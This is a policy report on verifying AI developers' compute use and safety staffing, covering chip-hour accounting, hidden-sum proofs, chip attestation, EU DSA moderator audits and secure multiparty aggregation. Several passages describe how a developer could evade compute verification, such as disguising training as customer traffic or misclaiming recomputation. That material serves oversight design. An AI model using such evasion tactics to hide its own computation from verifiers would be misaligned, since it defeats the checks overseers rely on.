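| 40% utilisation | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90% utilisation | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% utilisation, but in a number format that doubles the peak speed | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
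| 40% utilisation, but the "idle" chips were secretly working | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Each of these assumptions on its own still rules out a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a single month, but some combinations do not. With 90% utilisation and the faster number format, the developer could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Larger fleets make it harder to rule out a run of a given size. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is nearly 10% of this site's monthly supply. The same run would take 0.8% of the monthly supply of a fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. To rule it out, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of that fleet's chip-hours.

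### How much work the chips did

It is also difficult to establish that the 66 million hours were spent on the declared work. An electricity meter can show that a chip was busy, but the number of operations it performed depends on the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%.

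The first of three proposed ways to do the accounting is for the verifier to assume that the developer worked efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation but an honest developer achieved only 40%, a fifth of the hours spent on the declared work will look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieved 50%, the developer could use a fifth of the hours for something else without arousing suspicion.

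A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare it with the number the declared jobs needed. Recomputation complicates this comparison, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The developer may really have used the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to recalculate intermediate results. But a developer that had stored those results could claim to have recalculated them and use the spare operations for a secret job. The 3 million unexplained hours could not supply that many operations at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how many extra operations the verifier will accept. Banning recomputation completely would prevent this deception but make training much less efficient.

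Inspectors can also compare patterns over time, such as rises and falls in power use, with those the declared jobs should produce. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might disguise training as customer use by running it about 20% more slowly, a delay that a determined government could accept. To make this harder, inspectors could read an approved job's code while measuring its pattern, then watch for changes from that pattern.

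The verifier may not need to know exactly what some chips did. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing these chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer text questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. The verifier could then leave the group's hours out of the calculation without knowing how heavily the chips were used. But new ways to train over slow connections could defeat this check, and the restriction might prevent customers from using the chips for images or video.

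The verifier could also test what the servers hold in memory by filling it with random data and demanding pieces back at unpredictable moments. A server that had secretly kept a model would not have room for all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

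None of these checks would find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes that governments keep a register of who owns every advanced AI chip, starting at the factories. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. The register would make it harder to build a secret data centre, but it would not show who was renting the chips.

### Adding up totals without revealing them

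A developer with several sites may want to prove that its total is below a limit without revealing the total itself. Ordinary hashes can't do this, because adding two hashes gives a meaningless number. A hash of a bare chip-hour figure might not even keep it secret, since a rival could hash every whole number up to a billion and look for a match. A Pedersen commitment solves both problems by combining the figure with a secret random number:

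C(x, r) = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is a site's total, r is the random number, and g and h are public numbers whose relationship nobody knows. The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large fixed number. The random number hides x, and in practice the developer can't find a different total that fits the same commitment. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the totals:

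C(x₁, r₁) × C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

Suppose a developer is allowed to use up to 80 million chip-hours a month for research, and its three sites use 30, 25 and 20 million. The verifier multiplies the three commitments to get a commitment to 75 million, without learning that number. The developer must then prove that 80 million minus the hidden total is not negative. It writes the difference, 5 million, in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A number written in ordinary binary digits can't be negative, so this proof, called a range proof, shows that the total is within the limit. The developer also has to provide a range proof for each site, because it could otherwise lower the sum by committing to a negative figure for a site.

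The same method works for shares. To prove that safety work used at least a fifth of its compute, a developer would show that five times its safety hours minus its total hours is not negative. OpenAI could have used this proof for its 20% promise without publishing either figure, if it had defined both.

However, these proofs show only that the developer did the arithmetic correctly. If the third site really used 35 million chip-hours, the true total is 90 million, but the proof also works if the developer falsely enters 20 million for that site. It would also work if the developer left out a fourth site. The cryptocurrency Monero uses the same kind of commitment to hide the size of payments, but its system can check each payment against earlier ones. Chip-hour figures come from outside the system, so somebody has to measure them.

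A cloud company could make the commitment instead of the developer, using the hours on its invoices. The developer would then need the cloud company's help to understate its total, and the verifier would still not see how many hours the developer had bought. An auditor could open a few randomly chosen commitments and compare them with the invoices.

Range proofs are a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya hopes more complex ones could eventually replace the secure facility by proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. In one published test, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could check about 11,000 customer requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028%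 of the recorded requests broke the rules.

The 100 chips would be only 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's example. Cankaya estimates that the same check would need ten times as many chips for a model 100 times larger, assuming that the compute needed keeps rising as slowly with model size as it did in tests on much smaller models. The 0.028% is a share of requests, not of compute, and a few long requests can use much more compute than many short ones.

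### Signed reports from chips

A chip could also report its own work. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already support hardware attestation, which lets a customer check what software a rented machine has loaded before sending it private data. This is part of "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is working on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the system did not yet cover jobs spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

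Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign a certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced a model. A limited open-source version of these certificates already exists. If each certificate included the job's chip-hours, the verifier could add them up to get a total. But a developer could discard some certificates, so the chips would have to run only software that issues them. Numbering the certificates in order would also help, because a gap in the numbers would show that one was missing.

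The developer would have the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to attack them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's systems for confidential computing and related security. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws in finished chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

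Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. If anyone tampered with the case, a separate detection system would erase the secret key used to sign reports. The processors could combine their figures to confirm that a model took "less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact amount. The hidden-sum method could then use figures that the developer had not entered itself, but only for chips inside working cases.

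### What exists so far

| Check | Already built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and phone companies use them; the German exchange Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices | Taps that rival states could rely on in an AI data centre |
| Exact reruns | Prototype for a model with 4 billion parameters | Fast software for the largest models |
| Secure facility | Similar systems that analyse nuclear warheads and release only a yes-or-no answer | A version for AI |
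| Memory tests | Early experiments | A test over a network that can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Proofs of a model's answers | Tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters | Proofs that reproduce a chip's exact rounding |
| Range proofs for totals | Everyday use in cryptocurrencies | Apparently any trial with a developer's compute |
| Signed reports from chips | On sale, with limited functions | Strong protection against the chips' owner, and complete receipts |
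| Tamper-proof cases with a second processor | Design only | A working product |

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But the layers might share a weakness, for example if one supplier had tampered with both the chips and the taps. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner.

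Verifiers can also make up for immature technology with more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code the chips are running. Rival states might refuse this access, but a national regulator could require it by law, and an auditor could ask for it in a contract. The regulator and the auditor would also have invoices and witnesses, so they could check a company's total without most of this technology.

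Developers could use simple commitments now. Shavit suggested that companies start by publishing hashes of their training transcripts. A company that adopted Dean and Larsen's audit could also give its auditor a hash of the job log every evening. The company could still write false entries, but it couldn't change a project's label after learning that the auditor had chosen that project.

### Whether totals are enough

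Even a perfectly verified total might not show whether a state was keeping an agreement. Cankaya expects that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop secret AI development. A state that had agreed to use only approved models and to ban their use in cyberattacks could break both rules without changing its compute total. Cankaya therefore wants records detailed enough to identify every calculation a model performs.

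This objection is persuasive for rules about how people use AI, but less so for limits on compute. If a state promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is what the verifier needs. A cap on research compute falls in between, because the verifier needs both the total and enough detail to tell research from customer use.

The detailed records would not automatically give a total either. A random sample can show that very few recorded jobs were false, but the verifier would still have to add up the compute used by all the recorded jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done. The working paper covers this step only briefly and leaves much of it to research that others have yet to publish.

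### More assurance and more exposure

More detailed records also give a spy more to steal. In August 2026 an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks compared this problem with the failed 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. On-site inspections were proposed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also see military secrets. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

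Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the site of the test with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. Even 6% might deter a government if the harm from getting caught would far outweigh the gain from the test. A limit on compute would require a similar judgement. Engineers can calculate what a developer might do with 3 million unexplained chip-hours, but politicians would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

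Compute may be harder to check than missiles in silos, which are large, stay in one place and have an obvious purpose. The same chips in a data centre can be used to serve customers, train models and do military work. An inspector checking whether a country is keeping to a training limit might also learn how fast it could expand its computing power, or which sites its intelligence agencies use.

The article argues that AI can help a verifier detect violations but can also help it extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A government also has to consider what better AI systems might find in the same data years later. If the government responds by giving inspectors less information, its rival will be less certain that it is complying and may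 demand more inspections.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in 2011, offered one way to balance these concerns. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of their long-range nuclear weapons in confidence, but the public saw only summary totals. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Rival states could likewise exchange lists of chips and data centres while publishing only the totals. But most of the secrets concern how a country has used its chips, which a chip count would not show.

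Private checks are meant to do for computer records what those covers did for warheads. In Cankaya's system, the original data never leaves the developer's site, even in encrypted form. A glass splitter sends the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, and the developer can recalculate each hash to make sure it contains nothing else. The developer's equipment then resends the hashes at random intervals, in case the verifier's device has hidden a message in their timing.

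Small leaks would still be possible. The verifier's computer could convey one bit of information by choosing whether to give a wrong answer. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so a few hundred false faults might be enough to leak one if the computer had access to it. Cankaya would allow only a limited number of faults before an investigation begins. The number of hashes might also show how busy a site was, unless the taps sent the same number every hour.

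A War on the Rocks article calls for "filterability", which means that inspectors can get the evidence they need without receiving other secrets, and the inspected country can confirm what the inspectors took away. Cankaya's design comes close to this in theory. But according to the article, no one has proven that any system could achieve this against a determined state. There has been no full trial to settle the question.

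## Counting staff: content moderators under the EU Digital Services Act

Chip records can show how a developer uses its computing power, but not how many of its staff work on safety. No law appears to require AI developers to publish that number and have it audited. The closest model is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to report on their content moderators and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The platforms publish their staffing totals but keep the evidence behind them secret.

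### What the public and the regulators see

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42(2), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires very large platforms to report the "human resources" they dedicate to moderating content for EU users, broken down by official language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills and training, and give accuracy figures for each language. The European Commission says the largest services report twice a year.

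The language breakdown is more useful than a single total, because a platform could truthfully report 2,000 moderators and have only one who reads Estonian. But readers can't add up the language figures to get the total, because some moderators work in several languages. If 30 of a platform's 100 moderators each cover two languages and the rest cover one, the figures add up to 130.

Early reports differed in format, which made platforms hard to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates that cover the staffing reports, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026. If a platform halves its Polish-speaking team, the change should now be easier to notice, though a common format does not ensure that the figures are accurate.

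Under Article 42(5), platforms may remove material from the published versions of their audit reports and risk assessments if it is confidential, or if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses or could harm users or public security. They must still send the Commission and the national regulator the complete versions and explain the removals. The exception covers the audit and risk documents rather than the moderation reports, so platforms apparently can't use it to withhold their staffing figures. In the published audits of the social network X, the names of many documents and interviewees are blank, so readers often can't tell what the auditor inspected.

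### How auditors tested the figures

The auditors have a right to see a platform's data and visit its premises, and they must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two standard levels. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, compared the first 19 audit reports, which platforms published in 2024. The auditors reached these verdicts on the staffing duty:

| Verdict | Services | Main problems |
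|---|---|---|
| Compliant | AliExpress, Apple's App Store, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Pinterest, TikTok, Wikipedia, Zalando | None reported for this duty |
| Partly compliant | Amazon, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube | Amazon gave figures by store instead of language; the others lacked accuracy figures by language |
| Not compliant | Booking.com, X | Neither gave moderators' qualifications; accuracy figures were missing for some or all languages |
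| No conclusion | LinkedIn | Too few controls over how staff prepared the figures |
| Duty did not apply | Bing, Google Search | |

Most of these problems were missing information or figures in the wrong form. Meta had also miscalculated some of its platforms' moderator figures in two successive reports, but it disclosed the errors itself. LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced its figures, so its auditor could not trace them to their source, though they may still have been right.

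X's audits show that an auditor may do little to test a headcount. In X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), the consulting firm FTI treated the staffing requirements as "binary" and looked mainly at whether X's published report contained the required details. FTI asked X to validate the data in writing, but X's reply referred back to the same report with some extra context, so it added little evidence about the number of moderators. When FTI asked for more about moderators' qualifications and language skills, X refused and cited privilege. FTI reached a negative conclusion because information was missing, without finding that the headcount was wrong.

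For the following year's audit, X (2025) hired the accounting firm BDO, which gave a positive conclusion. BDO questioned X, then read the published report and confirmed that it contained the staffing breakdown, qualifications and accuracy figures. BDO does not report comparing the figures with payroll, contracts or shift records. If X had reported 500 German-speaking moderators but had only 300, the steps BDO described would probably not have revealed it.

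DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found X's change of auditor from FTI to BDO noteworthy because FTI's report had been relatively critical. X may have had other reasons for the change, and by the time of BDO's audit it had apparently added the accuracy figures that FTI found missing. Still, a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one whose conclusions it dislikes.

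DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. A benchmark for a staffing total would have to specify whether someone who moderates content one day a week counts as a moderator. If each platform decides this itself, two auditors could approve figures that measure different things.

Auditors did more thorough work on some other duties. The DSA requires large services to have an independent compliance team. In an audit of YouTube that Google published, EY inspected organisation charts, job descriptions and the team members' credentials. EY treated an error of more than 5% as significant. Zalando's auditor recalculated some of the company's moderation figures from internal data, and the results differed from the published figures. An auditor could combine these methods to check a headcount by applying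 the platform's own counting rule to the raw staff records and comparing the result with the published total.

Outsiders can independently check some figures about moderation decisions, because platforms must send their reasons for each decision to a public database. X reported 19,828 automated actions, but Zornetta notes that the database contained no decisions for the same period that X had labelled as automated. FTI had found X compliant with its duty to supply the database. No similar public record lets outsiders check how many moderators a platform has.

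In an overview of the second round of audits, KPMG (2026) reported that outcomes were steadily improving but that transparency reporting remained difficult. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the system's reputation.

### AI developers the law already covers

Several AI developers already count moderators under the DSA, because they or their parent companies run large platforms. Google reports on Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping, and Meta reports on Facebook and Instagram. X has the same owner as the developer of the Grok models. But the staffing figures cover people who moderate content on these platforms, not researchers who study whether a new AI model could deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

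The law now also covers ChatGPT, which the European Commission lists as a very large online search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The search function will be subject to risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports, and Ireland's regulator will help the Commission supervise it.

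However, OpenAI probably won't have to report ChatGPT's moderators, because Article 42(2) names online platforms and not search engines. That is presumably why auditors marked the duty as not applicable to Bing and Google Search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", so it could conceivably classify other parts of ChatGPT as a platform later.

Auditors may learn more about OpenAI's staffing by checking a different duty. Under Article 41(7), the managers of a very large platform or search engine must ensure that it devotes adequate resources to managing the risks the DSA covers, such as illegal content and harm to minors. The law sets no minimum number of people. FTI reported that it had received no evidence about resource management at X. A year later, BDO inspected a document showing people's job titles and concluded that X had allocated resources. A list of titles can show that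 people have been assigned to the work, but it is weak evidence that there are enough of them or that they spend much time on it.

### What developers say about their safety staff

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The code does not specify how many people would be appropriate or require developers to publish a staffing total. The Commission's AI Office could ask a developer for one, but would need payroll or similar records to check the answer.

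Outside safety ratings rely partly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sends developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices. If a developer replied that 300 people worked on safety, the institute could compare the answer with public information, but it has no right to inspect the developer's staff records. Answers from different companies may also not be comparable, because one might count its security engineers and another only its alignment researchers.

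Companies also volunteer figures in announcements. In August 2026 Anthropic said that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. That would be almost 3% of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Anthropic does not appear to have published any independent check of the claim, and published accounts of its share-sale filing contain no staff breakdown to check it against.

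The figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the engineers moved permanently or for a few weeks, or whether they moved full-time or part-time. If 40 people left the security, reliability and privacy teams over the same period, the net gain would be only 110. Reliability work also includes keeping a product online for paying customers, which many people would not call safety. An auditor could ask for a list of the 150 engineers, confirm when each one changed jobs, check what they worked on before and after, and return three months later to see how many had stayed.

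### The evidence an auditor could use

An auditor has to establish that the people exist and that they do the work the developer claims. Payroll is good evidence that they exist but poor evidence of what work they do.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The company paid this person during the period | Contractors, and what employees actually did |
| Employment contracts and supplier invoices | Job title, contracted hours and staff from other firms | Changes of role since the contract |
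| Organisation charts from several dates | Who belonged to each team, and when | Split roles, and teams that changed only their name |
| Time records | How people divided their hours | False or careless entries |
| Interviews | What people worked on last week | Staff who exaggerate, misremember or fear their managers |

The auditor should look for agreement between sources that different people control. A manager who wants to meet a staffing target might relabel existing staff as safety researchers, but a payroll department has no obvious reason to invent them. The auditor could also read a few weeks of a person's code changes and project documents, which are hard to fake afterwards.

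Contractors make the count harder because they may not appear on the company's own payroll. Many platforms hire moderators through outsourcing firms, and AI developers use outside workers to test models and label training data. An auditor can use the supplier's invoices instead, though these may give hours rather than names. If a supplier billed 96,000 hours over six months and a full-time worker works 960 hours in that time, the invoices represent 100 full-time equivalents, which could be 100 full-time workers or 200 half-time workers.

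People with several roles can make headcounts and time records unreliable. An engineer who builds a tool to monitor AI models may also use it to improve a product, and might honestly record the same afternoon as either monitoring or product work. The auditor needs a rule for such work before looking at any names, because otherwise the developer can argue each case after seeing which answer helps it.

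Renaming a team can make staff numbers appear to grow. Suppose a developer says its safety staff rose from 200 to 300 in a year, but 70 of the additional staff came from a reliability team that was renamed "AI safety engineering" and kept doing the same work. The real increase is 30. Comparing organisation charts from both dates would reveal the transfer, and interviews could establish whether the work had changed. Counting by team name can also show an apparent decline, as such a count would have fallen to zero when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

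The European Commission's rules for DSA audits let several organisations share the work, provided each is independent and together they have the right expertise. In an audit of an AI developer, accountants could check payroll and invoices while AI researchers judged whether projects were really about safety. The auditors could work from employee ID numbers instead of names and publish only the total, since staff records contain personal details that outsiders don't need.

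### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims to have 300 safety staff. An auditor obtains the list, chooses 60 people at random and examines their work. The auditor finds that 48 of them, or 80%, mainly do safety work, and so estimates that 240 of the 300 do.

Another random sample would probably give a slightly different answer. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

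Here p is the share of the sample that passed, 0.8, and n is the sample size, 60. The interval is 0.8 ± 0.10, or about 70% to 90% of the list, so the number of safety staff is roughly 210 to 270. (The true interval is slightly narrower, about 213 to 267, because the auditor has examined a fifth of the whole list.)

The developer's claim of 300 is well outside this range, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Under a 5% threshold like EY's, the auditor could accept an error of up to 15 people, but the estimated error is 60. The auditor could report that the claim was too high without naming anyone or revealing the estimate.

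A larger sample would narrow the range, but the auditor would have to examine about 136 of the 300 people to estimate the number to within 15. At that point it may be simpler to check everyone. Being able to do so is an advantage of auditing staff rather than chips or computing jobs. One interviewer could interview all 300 people in about eight weeks at an hour each, and the auditor could save time by interviewing only those whose records were unclear.

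The result also depends on the word "mainly". Suppose the 48 people who passed spend an average of 70% of their time on safety, and the other 12 spend 20%. The sample average is 60%, so the 300 people on the list provide 180 full-time equivalents of safety work. The developer could cite 300 names, 240 people who mainly do safety work, or 180 full-time equivalents. The audit report should state which of these figures the auditor has confirmed.

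Sampling the list would not find safety staff whom the developer had left off it. Such omissions matter less for safety staff than for compute, because a developer that wants to look careful has little reason to hide safety researchers. It has more reason to leave other workers out of its total workforce, which would raise the reported share working on safety. If 240 of 5,000 employees do safety work, the share is 4.8%, but including 1,500 contractors who do other work lowers it to 3.7%. An auditor checking the share should therefore look hardest for workers missing from the total.

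### When AI agents do much of the work

A headcount is a reasonable measure of effort if each employee does roughly one person's work. AI agents are making this less true. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic based the 26% figure on ratings by its own models, so before relying on it, an auditor would need people to rate a sample of the same work.

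AI agents could change the balance of work a great deal without changing the headcount. Suppose a developer has 300 safety researchers and 1,000 people making its models more capable, so 23% of these staff work on safety. If agents add the work of one extra person for each safety researcher and four for each of the others, safety's share of the work is only about 11%. An auditor could confirm every name on the staff list and still miss the difference. A single company-wide figure such as Anthropic's 26% would not help, because it is not broken down by the type of research the agents were doing.

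There is no agreed rate for converting agents into people, and any rate would probably go out of date with the next model. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Based on OpenAI's figures for daily use, its median researcher uses more than $150,000 of inference over 250 working days, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $1.75 million. Agents may cost more than the salaries of researchers like these, though the cost of an agent's work does not measure its value.

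Developers would do better to report staff time and the agents' compute separately for each kind of research. The job log that Dean and Larsen propose could supply the compute figures. The DSA already requires similar reporting for content moderation, where software has long made many of the decisions. Platforms must report on their human moderators and on their automated systems, including how accurate those systems are.

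Headcount is still useful for measuring work that a company should not leave to agents, such as investigating a serious incident or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Alongside the number of agents, it can also show how thinly human supervision is spread. If 300 people supervise 3,000 agents, each is responsible for ten. If the company then triples the number of agents without hiring anyone, an audit would still correctly report 300 safety staff, but each would have to supervise 30 agents.

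## Publishing a combined total without exposing any one company

Online platforms have to publish how many moderators they have. AI developers would resist publishing how many chips they have, but a regulator or trade body could add up several developers' figures and publish only the sum. The EU already does this for data centres' energy use. Employers in Boston have done it for pay, without even the organisers seeing any one employer's figures. If the sum covers only a few developers, however, a rival can work out a good deal about the others.

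### Europe's register of data centres

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires a yearly report on every EU data centre whose installed IT equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. The operator reports the site's owner, location, installed power, total energy use, IT equipment energy use, water use and data traffic. Operators must also keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which would help an inspector.

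Officials could use these reports to estimate compute. If an AI chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a site that used 1,226 gigawatt-hours in a year could have run about 100,000 chips continuously. But these reports, like the cluster reports under the 2023 US order, would not show which developers had rented the chips. The register also doesn't count AI chips. Its measure of server capacity relies on ratings for conventional processors and probably reveals little about AI work.

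The Commission can see the figures for every site, and each national government can see those for its own territory. Both must keep them confidential, much as the Commission must protect trade secrets under the AI Act. The public gets totals for each country and for the EU, including the number of data centres, their installed power, and their energy and water use. It also gets averages such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by that of its IT equipment.

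These totals do not always hide individual data centres. The Commission can publish a country's average for one type or size of data centre only if at least three centres are in that category, but the regulation sets no minimum for the national totals. If only one data centre in a country reports, the national total is that centre's figure. Three centres with the same owner would meet the minimum for averages, because it is based on the number of centres, not companies.

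### The dispute over secrecy

The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, already said it would publish the data in aggregate. Microsoft and the trade body DigitalEurope then proposed identical wording to keep every site's figures confidential, even if someone filed a freedom-of-information request. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that the Commission put their wording into law almost word for word.

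DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that some of the data was commercially sensitive, and that attackers could use figures for electricity and data traffic to identify the most important sites. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes how journalists requested the figures from all 27 EU governments. The group has since taken the matter to the committee that oversees the treaty.

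As a compromise, one requester, Papaevangelou, asked for each site's figures without its name. Omitting the names might protect a small data centre, but if a country has only one site above 100 megawatts, anyone could recognise it from its electricity use.

According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. But many did not report even when promised secrecy. Only about 770 data centres reported, or 36% of those that should have, so nearly 1,400 were missing. The Commission considered 80% of the data it received accurate and reliable. Its fear has some basis, though, because Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality also damaged the 2025 round.

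A national total with so many sites missing could be far too low, or only slightly low if the missing sites are small. An outside figure can help show which. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 68 terawatt-hours for the electricity that EU data centres used in 2024. If the register's total for that year were 40 terawatt-hours, the missing 28 would need an explanation. Some of it would come from sites below 500 kilowatts, which don't have to report.

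In September 2026 the Commission adopted rules for public labels on individual data centres, subject to a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that a site with a PUE of 1.15 or less would be rated A, and a site with a PUE above 1.9 would be rated G. The first labels are due by August 2027, and each site's total electricity use will stay secret.

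Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that such ratios hide how much strain a site puts on the electricity grid. This is true, because a site that uses 115 gigawatt-hours to supply its IT equipment with 100 has the same PUE as a site ten times larger. That is a serious fault in a label meant for a data centre's neighbours, but it would help a developer that wants to publish its safety share without revealing its total compute.

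### The Boston pay study

Officials can read every entry in the EU register, but employers in Boston wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay without showing their payrolls to anyone. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, grew out of a pledge the mayor made in 2013, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Secure MPC Webinar Notes* (2019). Researchers at Boston University supplied a method called secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data private.

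The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* explains that employers submit encrypted payroll data for their full-time staff and that the council sees only the combined results. Calculating an average pay gap requires only four sums, computed from the encrypted data: total pay and number of employees, for women and for men.

In *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*, Brown reported that an early round covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, a gap of 23 cents. The gap was later 30 cents, then fell to 21 in 2023. *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) called this the first measured progress since reporting began in 2016. The drop may show that women's pay improved, but it could also reflect a change in which employers took part. To separate the two, the software could calculate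 another total for only the employers that took part both times.

The method is no longer used only with volunteers. Massachusetts now uses it for a database to which state law requires employers to report, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

AI developers could use the same method to publish the share of their combined staff who work on safety. Suppose three developers employ 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 people, of whom 100, 200 and 60 work on safety. The combined share is 3.6%, but the largest developer's share is 2%. The public could see whether the industry as a whole was doing more safety work, but not whether a particular company had kept its promises.

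### Three companies and random masks

A simple form of the calculation uses random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when everyone's figures are added. Suppose developers A, B and C have 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 chips. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number between zero and 10 million. One developer adds the number to its chip count, and the other subtracts it from its own. A and B choose 7,250,000, A and C choose 4,100,000, and B and C choose 2,900,000.

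If a result is negative or is 10 million or more, the developer adds or subtracts 10 million to bring it back into range. This stops anyone from guessing a chip count from the size of the masked figure.

| Developer | Calculation | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 + 7,250,000 + 4,100,000 − 10,000,000 | 1,950,000 |
| B | 300,000 − 7,250,000 + 2,900,000 + 10,000,000 | 5,950,000 |
| C | 100,000 − 4,100,000 − 2,900,000 + 10,000,000 | 3,100,000 |

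The regulator adds the three figures to get 11 million, then subtracts 10 million to get one million, the true number of chips. Each masked figure looks random to the regulator, so it learns only the total.

If C drops out after the developers agree on the masks, the other two masked figures add up to 7.9 million, which is meaningless because C's masks have not cancelled. The remaining developers would have to start again or use a more complicated method designed to handle dropouts.

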